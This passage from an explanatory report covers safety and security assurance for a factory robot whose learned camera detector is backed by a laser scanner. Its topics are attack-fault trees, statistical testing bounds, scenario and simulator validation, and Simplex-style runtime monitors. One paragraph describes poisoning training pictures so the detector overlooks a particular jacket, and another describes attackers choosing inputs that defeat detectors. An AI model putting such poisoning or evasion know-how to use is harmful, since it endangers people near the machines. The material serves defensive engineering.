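STPA-Sec may miss many well-known cyber threats because it includes no threat model, according to *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022), which applies the three methods to one ship system. STRIDE lists these threats well, so the paper recommends using STRIDE's results as input to the other methods.

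Failure Modes, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) works from the bottom up. It extends a much older table, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each function can fail, with the causes and effects. Nigam and colleagues explain that engineers normally score each failure's severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores to rank the failures. A mistyped trigger distance might score 9, 2 and 7, which gives 126.

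FMVEA adds attackers and the STRIDE threat types to the table, so an intruder's change to the trigger distance gets its own row. The severity is still 9, but the team has no good basis for the occurrence score, which in an FMEA reflects how often faults happen. The finished table supports a claim that the team considered every component. However, FMVEA handles only single causes of an effect, as Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević note in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, so an intruder who replaces the detector and also shortens the trigger distance would appear as two unrelated rows.

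### Attack-fault trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and breaks it down into causes. An attack tree does the same with an attacker's goal. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) combines the two, so that an attack can be one of the causes of a failure. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

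The analysts need a hazard from one of the other methods, failure data for the parts, and a list of possible attack steps. A small tree for the emergency stop, with invented numbers, could look like this.

- The emergency stop no longer protects people (OR).
  - Accidental failure (OR).
    - The scanner fails: 0.0000007 times an hour.
    - The brake controls fail: 0.0000003 times an hour.
  - Successful attack (AND).
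    - Somebody attempts an attack: once in ten years.
    - The intruder gets into the maintenance computer: 1 chance in 4.
    - The intruder shortens the trigger distance unnoticed: 1 chance in 5.

Even without numbers, analysts can identify the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. Here, a failure of either the scanner or the brake controls is enough by itself, but an attack needs all three of its parts. Nigam and colleagues suggest that security testers concentrate on events that can each cause the top event alone, because an attacker would need to trigger only one of them.

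A larger tree, for a collision at full speed, would have the detector and the scanner under an AND gate. Entry to the maintenance computer would appear beneath both, since an intruder there can change either device. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) points out that these diagrams are not strictly trees, because a branch can have several parents. Shared branches are useful in a safety case because they show where two protections claimed to be independent have a common cause of failure.

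### The rate nobody can measure

The two accidental failure rates in the example add up to 0.000001 failures an hour, and the robot runs for 4,000 hours a year, which gives 0.004 events a year. In the attack branch, multiplying the probabilities of 1 in 4 and 1 in 5 gives each attempt a 1 in 20 chance of success. At one attempt every ten years, that is 0.005 successful attacks a year. The branches meet at an OR gate and their overlap is negligible, so their rates can be added, for a total of 0.009 events a year, or about one every 111 years.

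The rate of one attempted attack every ten years is a guess. Another analyst could defend a rate of once in a thousand years for a robot in a quiet warehouse, or once a year for one in a weapons factory.

| Attempts a year | Successful attacks a year | Total events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00405 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.054 |

Attacks make up about 1% of the total at the low end and about 93% at the high end. If the factory will accept no more than 0.01 events a year, the robot passes only if people attempt to attack it less than about once in eight years. Ten years without an attempt wouldn't be enough to show that the rate is below this limit, because a factory that averages one attempt every eight years would have a 30% chance of seeing none in ten.

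*Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) points out that attackers use methods that do not appear in historical data, so longer records wouldn't help much either. The 1 in 20 chance of success is therefore unstable too.

Combining fault trees and attack trees also raises a smaller problem, because they calculate OR gates differently. If two routes into the robot have success chances of 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, the usual fault-tree rule gives 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.069. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* explains that attack trees take the larger value instead, here 0.05. This makes sense for an attacker who picks the best route, but 0.069 is closer to the truth if the attacker can try both. The difference is small compared with the thousandfold range in the attempt rate.

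### Rating the attacker's effort

Many methods rate how hard an attack would be instead of estimating how often attackers will try it. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) reports that EVITA, a European project on vehicle security, used attack trees to estimate this "attack potential". Such ratings usually consider the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. For example, forging a signed update might take months and a stolen key, so it would be rated harder than shortening the robot's trigger distance, which might take a laptop, the shared password and an afternoon.

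Engineers can use evidence to argue about these ratings because the ratings concern the robot and its protections. For example, a skilled tester can spend an afternoon trying to break into the maintenance computer and report the results. Engineers can also use the ratings to decide what to fix first, starting with weaknesses that allow attacks that are both dangerous and easy to carry out.

IEC 62443 similarly defines security levels that rise with the attacker's skill and resources. A railway talk at a meeting of the computing federation IFIP (2025) reported that everything in a zone tends to get the same target level, whatever its function or exposure. Some devices may then get more protection than they need.

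A rating of the effort an attack requires can't be added to a rate of accidental failures, such as 0.004 a year. A manager with money for either a second scanner or a better-protected network therefore can't use the rating to work out which would prevent more injuries. The rating also omits motive. Saboteurs in Poland stopped more than 20 trains by sending simple "radio-stop" commands with low-cost equipment (Mirzai, Avula and Damschen, 2025, *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Virtually Coupled Train Sets*). Analysts could have rated that attack as easy beforehand without knowing when anyone would attempt it. Ratings go out of date as equipment gets cheaper and AI tools reduce the skill required.

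NPSA advises organisations to examine how their assumptions about the prevalence, capabilities and motivations of attackers affect the case that a risk is tolerable. The robot's maker could state that its case holds only if attacks come less than once in eight years, but it would be better to make the case depend less on how often attacks happen. The fixed lower limit in the scanner would block this particular attack however often people tried it, unless they found a way round the limit.

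### Generating the analysis automatically

Large attack-fault trees take a long time to draw, and a software update can make them obsolete. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) present SAFT-GT, a set of programs that generates much of an attack-fault tree from a running system. They tried it on a small laboratory drone that receives its route over Wi-Fi.

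A safety expert draws the fault tree by hand and marks the events that an attack could cause. The software traces the data flows between the drone's programs, lists the software libraries they use, and searches a public database for known vulnerabilities. It attaches relevant vulnerabilities beneath the marked events, using handwritten fragments to fill in the steps between the two. Another program then calculates the mean time until the event at the top of the tree occurs.

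The search of about 272,400 database entries found 77 relevant vulnerabilities. The tree for injury to a person grew from 33 nodes to 1,845, and the whole process took about 15 minutes. Some of this growth is probably spurious, because the software also matched vulnerabilities by searching their descriptions, which Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge increases false positives. They kept the results partly to show that the programs could handle unrealistically large trees.

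The attempt rate is still a problem. SAFT-GT takes its attack probabilities from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a published vulnerability. Pekaric and colleagues convert each score into a constant rate by treating it as the chance of a successful attack within 30 days, so a score of 1% becomes about 0.12 successful attacks a year. But the score covers exploitation anywhere in the world, and an attack on an office computer in another country does not endanger the drone being analysed. They therefore use the result only to compare configurations of the same system, which is reasonable. A sharp drop in the calculated time after an update should be investigated.

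Pekaric and colleagues also showed the work to seven researchers in a two-hour workshop. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral on applicability. None of the seven had used it. They asked about unpublished vulnerabilities and about physical attacks, such as magnetic interference with the memory. SAFT-GT might well find an outdated library on the factory robot, but it wouldn't find a tilted scanner unless someone added that attack by hand.

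Sofia Guerra, Luca Maria Castiglione and Emil Lupu focus on attacks that affect safety, because most attacks on a connected system don't. Castiglione's 2024 thesis, *Identifying safety-critical attacks targeting cyber-physical systems*, presents a method called Cassandra. Its software derives sequences of threats that would end in harm and the paths through the system that make them possible. Castiglione applied it to railway traffic control, a power grid and avionics, in scenarios of increasing complexity.

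*Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS* (Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu, 2025) combines STPA-Sec and STRIDE with formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a model can break a stated rule. The results are used to generate parts of a safety case, in Goal Structuring Notation, that address whether the system can keep risk at an acceptable level during an attack. The paper's example is railway traffic control.

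Castiglione aims to make the analysis less subjective and more reproducible, and automation should help with both. Two teams using the same model should get the same attacks, but they would also both miss whatever the model omits. If nobody put the scanner's mounting bolt into the model, for example, the generated argument would leave it out and look just as complete.

### Whether joint analysis finds more

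A case study can show that a method for joint analysis is workable, but without a comparison it can't show that the method finds problems that two separate teams would miss if they exchanged their results. Lisova and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to 2017 and reduced 13,711 results to 33 papers that described a complete method and tried it on a case study. They concluded that the field was still developing.

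Later work has much the same limitation. *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026) reports that a combined analysis of a sample defence specification made it possible to identify risks that cross the disciplines, but separate teams might have identified them too. The ship study did compare methods on one system. It found that STRIDE and STPA-Sec have different strengths, which is a reason to use both, but separate teams could apply them.

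Asplund and colleagues report that in a project in their own organisations, 16% of the requirements concerned security. Of these, 5% had unexpected interactions with safety, which is 0.8% of all requirements. They suggest that finding such interactions early could save 20% of costs, because late changes to software can cost up to 25 times the original work. The 20% appears to be 0.8% multiplied by 25. If so, they assumed that every missed interaction would cost the maximum to fix, and the saving is probably much smaller.

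Even so, one missed interaction between safety and security can be serious. In a case that Asplund and colleagues describe, security engineers wanted a password on a ship's engine control, with a lockout after repeated mistakes. Safety engineers realised that the crew could be locked out in an emergency. The teams eventually agreed on a lock on the room's door instead, although this meant losing the record of who had used the control.

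Asplund and colleagues found this conflict without merging the safety and security disciplines. They prefer a short exchange between the two early in the project, using a table that links each security property of the data to the safety properties it could affect. They cite the concern that fully merging the disciplines could compromise the techniques of either one.

A fair trial would give several joint teams and several pairs of separate teams the same robot design, with the same planted problems and equal hours. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for requiring safety and security specialists to read each other's findings early is stronger than the case for any particular joint method.

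## Tests and simulation of the learned component

A hazard analysis can show that the robot's camera detector may miss someone, but engineers have to measure how often it does. They normally start with stored images and introduce real machinery and people in stages, because a missed detection on the factory floor could injure someone.

### From stored pictures to the factory floor

The first test uses held-out data, which are labelled pictures that the developers kept out of training. It takes little effort, so engineers can run 100,000 pictures through every new version of the detector and compare miss rates by posture, clothing and lighting. The results apply only to similar pictures. If the developers took all the test pictures in June, the results don't show how well the detector works in low winter sun. Held-out data also become less useful with repeated use, because a team that keeps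 adjusting the detector until it scores well on the same pictures is in effect training on them.

Closed-loop simulation tests the detector while the robot moves. The software computes what the camera would see, the detector's output changes the robot's speed, and the new speed changes the next image. Engineers can simulate a person stepping out from behind a pallet a thousand times, without putting anyone at risk, to check whether the detector, speed control and brakes work together. The results depend on how well the simulator imitates the camera, floor and people.

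In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the robot's own computer and controllers run the real software while a simulator supplies the camera signal. This is a good way to find timing problems. If the detector takes a quarter of a second longer on the robot's computer than on the developers' machine, the robot and a person walking towards it get about 0.6 metres closer during that delay.

On a test track, engineers test the whole robot, with dummies in place of people. They can check the simulator's assumptions, such as how quickly worn brakes slow a full load or how glare affects the image through a scratched lens. But each run takes minutes to set up, so they can try only a few conditions.

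The last stage is supervised operation in the real factory, with somebody ready to stop the robot. It is the first stage in which nobody chooses the encounters, so the mix of easy and difficult ones is realistic. The supervisor also affects the results, because if she stops the robot early, the engineers have to work out whether it would have hit anyone.

### When a missed person gets hurt

A detector's accuracy alone does not show how dangerous its errors are, because that also depends on where the robot is and how fast it is moving. The laser scanner already protects people who stand still. For someone walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second, the outcome depends on when the detector first reports them. The detector's report only slows the robot to 0.5 metres a second, and the scanner stops it once the person is within 1.2 metres. The results below assume the robot's usual speed, delay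 and braking.

| Distance at which the detector first reports the walker | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 metres | Robot stops with 0.48 metres to spare |
| 2.5 metres | Robot stops with 0.25 metres to spare |
| 2 metres | Robot hits the walker at 0.3 metres a second |
| 1.5 metres | Robot hits the walker at 0.8 metres a second |
| Never | Robot hits the walker at 1 metre a second |

Reporting the walker at 3 metres instead of 2.5 adds only 0.23 metres to the final gap. In the 3-metre case, the robot finishes slowing down and then continues at 0.5 metres a second until the scanner's stop takes effect, while in the 2.5-metre case it brakes continuously.

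A detector that never recognised anybody beyond 5 metres would score badly on a general set of pictures but cause no injuries here. A detector could also get a perfect score on close-up pictures, because it recognised everybody at 1.5 metres, and still let the robot hit people.

Engineers can study how a detector's errors affect a robot's behaviour by bypassing the detector and feeding false reports to the rest of the robot. For example, they can delete a person from the reports for half a second at different distances from the robot. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a safety test of this kind for driverless cars that doesn't depend on which component made the error.

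The acceptable miss rate also depends on how often the robot meets people. Suppose it has ten encounters an hour, and in one out of five the person is walking towards it. Over 4,000 hours a year it meets 8,000 such people. A detector that misses one in 2,000, or 0.05%, fails to report four of them, and those four have to get out of the way themselves. That miss rate is probably too high for this robot. The longer trigger distance of 2.25 metres, which lets the scanner protect walkers as well, therefore looks worthwhile despite the extra stops.

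### The zero-failure bound

If the engineers improve the detector and it then completes a long test without missing anyone, they can calculate an upper limit on its miss rate, but they still can't claim the rate is zero.

If each trial has the same probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

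(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit is about one failure in 1,000. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation, so supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million hours takes about three million failure-free hours. A robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would need 750 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 100 would need seven and a half years, with the same software throughout.

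*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a clean run would have at most a 5% chance if the true rate were above the limit. People can easily misread it as a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit.

Good detectors can also fail the test. One whose true failure rate is a third of the limit has only a 37% chance of getting through without a failure. After one failure, the engineers can extend the test by replacing the 3 in the formula with 4.7, or with 6.3 after two. Patching the software and restarting the count instead gives a detector more chances to pass by luck. If its failure rate is exactly at the limit and the patches achieve nothing, it has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The safety case should therefore record every attempt, including the failed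 ones.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the trials are independent. Suppose 60 volunteers each walk towards the robot 50 times, and the detector never misses. That makes 3,000 trials and an apparent limit of one miss in 1,000. But if the detector misses people because of their build or clothing, the other 49 walks by the same person add little, and the evidence is closer to that from 60 trials, which gives a limit of one in 20. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the calculation to trials that may be related. It finds that failures in a row call for more additional testing than the same number spread out.

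### RAND's calculation and Waymo's mileage

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive in tests to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years.

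This is the least demanding version, because real cars will have some failures. The distances for three aims, all at 95% confidence, are as follows.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
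| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements take more miles to demonstrate, and showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by driving them before release, and would need other methods as well.

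At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is close to the distance in RAND's first calculation, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would give only about 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo also counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways, while RAND's figure covers all roads.

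The software has also changed over that time. Most of these calculations assume a constant failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives software updates as one reason why that assumption may not hold.

The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes against a predicted 58. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in RAND's example. These are the company's own figures, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that their strength depends on how well Waymo reconstructs what human drivers would have done. Clubic also reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles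 to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo added 50 million miles in the latest quarter, and at that pace it would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion.

Waymo collected these miles by running a taxi service, so they don't contradict RAND's conclusion about testing before release. The maker of a new factory robot has no such record.

### Counting what the engineers already know

The maker may have results from earlier versions. Bayesian statistics can combine these with new test results, but engineers normally have to choose a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that choice.

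*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* uses a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers state only part of what they believe, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with it. Suppose they are 80% sure that the detector misses at most one approaching person in 10,000, and they need to show that it misses at most one in 1,000. The most pessimistic distribution puts an 80% chance on a miss rate of exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance on a rate just above one in 1,000. About 1,730 trials without a miss then raise their confidence to 95%, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure bound.

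If the engineers start out only 50% sure, they need about 3,270 trials, which is more than the simple bound requires. (The two methods define confidence differently, so neither answer is wrong.) The saving therefore comes entirely from assuming the engineers start out 80% sure, and an assessor should ask where that number came from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to test records that contain failures, which makes it more useful for cars.

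### Scenarios instead of hours

Most hours of ordinary operation are uneventful, so counting them is a slow way to learn about difficult situations. In scenario-based testing, engineers create them deliberately. They might begin with a sentence such as "a person crouches in the aisle as the robot approaches", then set ranges for distance, lighting and clothing, and then choose exact values, such as grey overalls, 3.2 metres away, in dim light.

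Coverage measures how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests reach. Full coverage is rarely possible. Eight conditions with ten values each give 100 million combinations, which would take more than three years to test at one second per simulation. A common compromise is to test every pair of values together at least once, which takes fewer than 200 tests here. But those tests could easily miss a detector failure that occurs only when low sun, grey overalls and a crouching posture coincide.

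Zhao and colleagues raise two further problems with coverage. Somebody has to divide continuous quantities such as brightness into steps, and the choice is partly arbitrary. Even 100% coverage also doesn't give the failure rate in operation. For that, the engineers have to know how often each scenario occurs:

overall failure probability = sum of (share of encounters × failure probability) over all scenarios

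For the robot's original test, with 1% of people crouching, this gives 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about one miss in 1,000 encounters. If the engineers had tested 500 encounters of each type, they would have expected about 25 misses, a rate of 2.5%. That rate is about 25 times too high for the factory, but they can correct it with the formula if they know how often people crouch.

Zhao and colleagues show that neither chosen scenarios nor random encounters always find more faults. Chosen scenarios do better in this example. If a system misses 5% of crouching people and engineers divide 1,000 tests equally among 20 scenarios, the 50 tests with crouching people have a 92% chance of revealing at least one miss. In 1,000 random encounters, only about ten people would be crouching, and the chance falls to 40%.

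Now suppose the detector also misses one in 200 people wearing a certain jacket. Half the workforce wears this jacket, and it is one of the 20 scenarios. The 50 tests of that scenario have a 22% chance of revealing the fault, while the random encounters include about 500 people wearing the jacket and have a 92% chance. This fault would cause five times as many misses in the factory as the first. A maker would benefit from using both methods.

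Zhao and colleagues also warn against judging a test by the number of faults it finds. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of these would make little difference to a single robot, but if 5,000 robots ran the same software, each fault would cause a failure about once a year.

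### The scenarios nobody thought of

A list of scenarios omits any that nobody thought of. ISO 21448, the standard for road-vehicle hazards that occur without a fault, therefore treats known and unknown scenarios separately. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues summarise its approach in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). For known scenarios, engineers test the sensors, the planning software and the complete vehicle. For unknown ones, the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long fleet tests, and it requires monitoring after release.

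Statistics can give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose the robot's engineers sort 1,000 encounters into types and find 12 types that occurred only once. A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type at about 12 in 1,000. This estimate doesn't show whether the new type is dangerous, and it applies only to the factory and season in which the engineers collected the data.

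The standard's example for the remaining risk again uses distance driven. It concerns automatic emergency braking that triggers when nothing is there, which could cause another vehicle to hit the car from behind. The acceptance criterion is that false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If people in some country drive 500 billion kilometres a year and have 250,000 such collisions (both figures invented), they average one every 2 million kilometres. By the zero-failure bound, the maker needs about 6 million kilometres without false braking.

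The comparison is cautious in one way, because most false braking doesn't lead to a collision. But Betschinske and colleagues note that it leaves out the collisions an emergency braking system fails to prevent, which makes the system's benefit look larger than it is.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that the calculation in ISO 21448 would require an unfeasible distance of road testing for self-driving cars whose drivers can look away until prompted to take over. The draft specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests that these cars need about as much road testing as today's best driver-assistance systems, so its figure needs some other justification.

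A review of published ways to reduce road testing found that every one had missing steps or other substantial weaknesses, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Continental, which supplies automated driving technology, funded the work and would have gained from the opposite result, which makes the finding more believable.

### Checking the simulator

Much of this testing takes place in simulation, so engineers need evidence that the simulator's results carry over to the real robot. Realistic images aren't enough, because a simulator could render convincing people and still model the braking incorrectly or leave out the glare that makes the detector fail.

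Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates in reality and in simulation. Engineers run similar scenarios in both, then calculate how likely it is that the two rates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Part of any difference comes from the limited number of runs, and more runs reduce it. The rest is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

In an example with invented numbers, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%), and the simulator produces 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). The calculated probability that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points is 83%, below the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the probability to 91%. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

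A run of 50,000 simulations then puts the simulated car's failure rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Allowing for the 2-point tolerance, the real car's rate could be nearly 5%. That tolerance is also far too wide for a robot that should fail only once in a million hours.

Rare failures create a worse problem. If neither the real tests nor the simulation produces a failure, the two failure rates match, but the engineers have learned very little about the simulator. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also using evidence about the physical models and how carefully the simulator was built. They add that similar rates can come from completely different failures. For example, a simulator in which the robot hits only crouching people could have the same failure rate as a factory in which it hits only people carrying boxes.

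It is worse for a simulator to miss a real hazard, which could hurt someone, than to produce a failure that never happens in reality, which wastes some engineering time. Zhao and colleagues say their test should eventually treat these two errors differently. They also find that the field still lacks rigorous ways to convert a simulator's accuracy into a measurable level of risk.

### Models that choose the action

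Vision-language-action models are harder to test than the robot's detector because they output actions, and each action changes what the camera sees next. A recording of a human driver can't show what would have happened if the model had steered differently from the driver. Developers therefore depend heavily on closed-loop simulation.

The CARLA Leaderboard is a popular test for driving that runs models along set routes with varied traffic and weather. Yu and colleagues report that models of this kind do well on it. Models receive penalty points for mistakes, which are useful for ranking them, but a score doesn't give the probability of injuring someone in an hour of driving. The conditions also limit what the results can support. For example, Yu and colleagues' safety case for SimLingo specifies that the sensor is a camera and that other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.

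Robot arms that follow spoken instructions are slow to test in reality because somebody has to reset the objects after each attempt. If an arm lifts a heavy part 50 times without dropping it, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of about 6% on its drop rate, so the test can't rule out 12 drops in a shift of 200 lifts. If another model drops the part twice in 50 attempts and a third drops it five times, the difference between those two could easily be chance. All these trials may also have used the same instruction, while workers will phrase theirs in many ways.

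### Why attack falls outside these statistics

All the failure rates in these calculations are averages over the encounters that the engineers expect, and the formula for the overall failure probability weights each scenario by how often it occurs. But an attacker can choose the scenario. If a certain combination of lamp and clothing makes the detector miss a person, somebody who knows this can cause a miss almost every time, even if the combination would occur by accident only once in 5,000 years.

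Longer tests can still miss a deliberate attack. If someone has tampered with the training pictures so that the detector overlooks a particular jacket, the robot can run for three million hours without a failure as long as nobody wears that jacket. The assumption that trials are independent also fails, because an attacker can repeat whatever worked. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but driving the number of miles they calculate would not reveal an attack that nobody had tried yet.

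Simulated pedestrians who behave randomly have the same limitation, because an attacker's behaviour is not random. Engineers can instead ask skilled testers to search for inputs that defeat the detector. Any such input gives the engineers a specific problem to fix. If the testers find none, the engineers learn that a search with that much effort and skill failed, but they can't convert this result into a failure rate.

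## Independent protection and runtime monitoring

Engineers can keep improving the robot's detector, or they can build the robot so that people are safe even when the detector misses them.

### Trusting the component or guarding it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two ways to argue that a machine with learned components is safe. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers train, test and restrict the learned component carefully, then rely on its good behaviour in the safety case. From the dependability perspective, they rely on it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that they can assure with conventional engineering. The robot's laser scanner is a guard. The two perspectives are the ends of a spectrum, and the paper concentrates on the dependability end.

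Testing alone supports only limited predictions about reliability. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Commercial aircraft need a critical failure rate of about one in a billion hours, and a test of that length would take about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers can justify such a low rate because they also examine the design. If the examination makes them 95% confident that a control program contains no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of another 10n failure-free hours. Engineers can't examine a neural network in this way, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training.

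With a guard, engineers can claim in the safety case that the robot stops for people even if the detector misses them. The evidence for this claim concerns a scanner, a distance and brakes, which engineers know how to assess.

This approach suits some machines particularly well. A drone flown by learned software may be safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, and a conventional navigation system can check its position and trigger an override at the boundary. Sometimes the owner can simplify the machine's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle its own isolated track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception. A fenced lane would do the same for the robot, but people could no longer cross the aisle freely.

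### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture is a common way to connect a guard to a learned controller. Its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*.

1. The advanced controller, which may contain learned components, proposes the next action.
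2. A monitor checks whether the machine is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback controller can still keep it safe.
3. If the machine is about to leave the recoverable states, the monitor takes control away from the advanced controller. This rule is the switching condition.
4. The fallback controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, brings the machine to a lower-risk state.
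5. In some versions, the advanced controller regains control once the machine is well inside the recoverable states.

The fallback controller doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced one. For example, brakes can stop a delivery robot even though they can't deliver its load. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the advanced controller can propose anything but moves the machine only while the monitor allows it. The advanced controller doesn't have to be software, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a human pilot as one possibility.

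The switching condition has to allow for movement between checks. A common method is to calculate how far the machine's state can change from one check to the next and switch that much earlier, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes.

The robot's monitor compares the scanner's reading with the trigger distance. The robot needs 1.05 metres to stop from full speed. If the scanner takes ten readings a second (an invented figure), the robot can travel 0.15 metres between readings, so the brakes must trigger at 1.20 metres. This is the robot's present setting, which leaves no margin in the worst case. If someone is walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second, the gap between them shrinks by 2.25 metres while the robot stops and by up to 0.25 metres between readings, so the brakes must trigger at 2.5 metres.

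Other machines need a more complex condition for switching. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that calculates every position a vehicle could reach in the near future and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

Returning control to the advanced controller also takes care. In traditional Simplex designs, the fallback controller stays in charge permanently after a switch, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version can switch back and also retrains the learned controller after its mistakes. Nesti and colleagues use two thresholds to switch between controllers that balance a pole on a motor-driven arm. They combine the angles and speeds of the pole and arm into an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the states from which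 the fallback controller can recover. The fallback controller takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls to 0.1, which prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

One bad command could carry the pendulum past the edge of the recoverable states before that monitor's next check. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction step that would prevent this, partly to save computing time and partly because their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious. They sampled the edge repeatedly in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable state that the monitor would have accepted. They acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee there are none.

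Engineers can also drop the requirement to verify the fallback controller in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace it with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands. This approach could help where every good fallback is complicated. The robot gains little from it, because engineers can already verify that its brakes work.

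### When both protections fail

The robot runs into somebody at full speed only if the detector and the scanner both fail. For this calculation, suppose the maker has adopted the 2.5-metre trigger distance, so that the scanner covers people walking towards the robot as well. The robot meets people ten times an hour, and its detector misses one in 1,000. In a dusty factory the scanner might fail on one demand in 10,000, which is worse than the one in 100,000 used earlier. If the failures are independent, the hourly rate of double failures is

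10 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

At 4,000 hours a year, this is one double failure in 250 years. Now suppose that one in 100 detector misses has a cause that also disables the scanner. Dark, matt overalls might blend into the background and also reflect too little laser light, or dust from a grinder might cover both devices. The rate from shared causes is

10 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This is a hundred times worse, or one double failure every two and a half years. A better scanner would hardly help. If its own failure rate fell to one in 100,000, the rate of independent double failures would fall tenfold, but shared causes would still produce 0.0001 double failures an hour.

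Bloomfield and Rushby consider two systems that each fail on one demand in 10,000. They call it simplistic to multiply these rates and claim that both will fail on only one demand in 100 million. Some situations are difficult for any perception system, so several systems may fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers have no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, but can justify modest confidence.

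To show that the scanner also misses no more than one in 100 of the people the detector misses, the robot's maker would need about 300 detector misses in which the scanner worked every time. One robot would take seven and a half years to collect them, but a fleet of 15 could do it in six months. To show that shared causes add no more risk than independent failures, the maker would need 30,000 misses, or 750 robot-years. Neither device logs a person whom both of them missed, so somebody has to report the collision or near miss.

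### How an attacker creates a common cause

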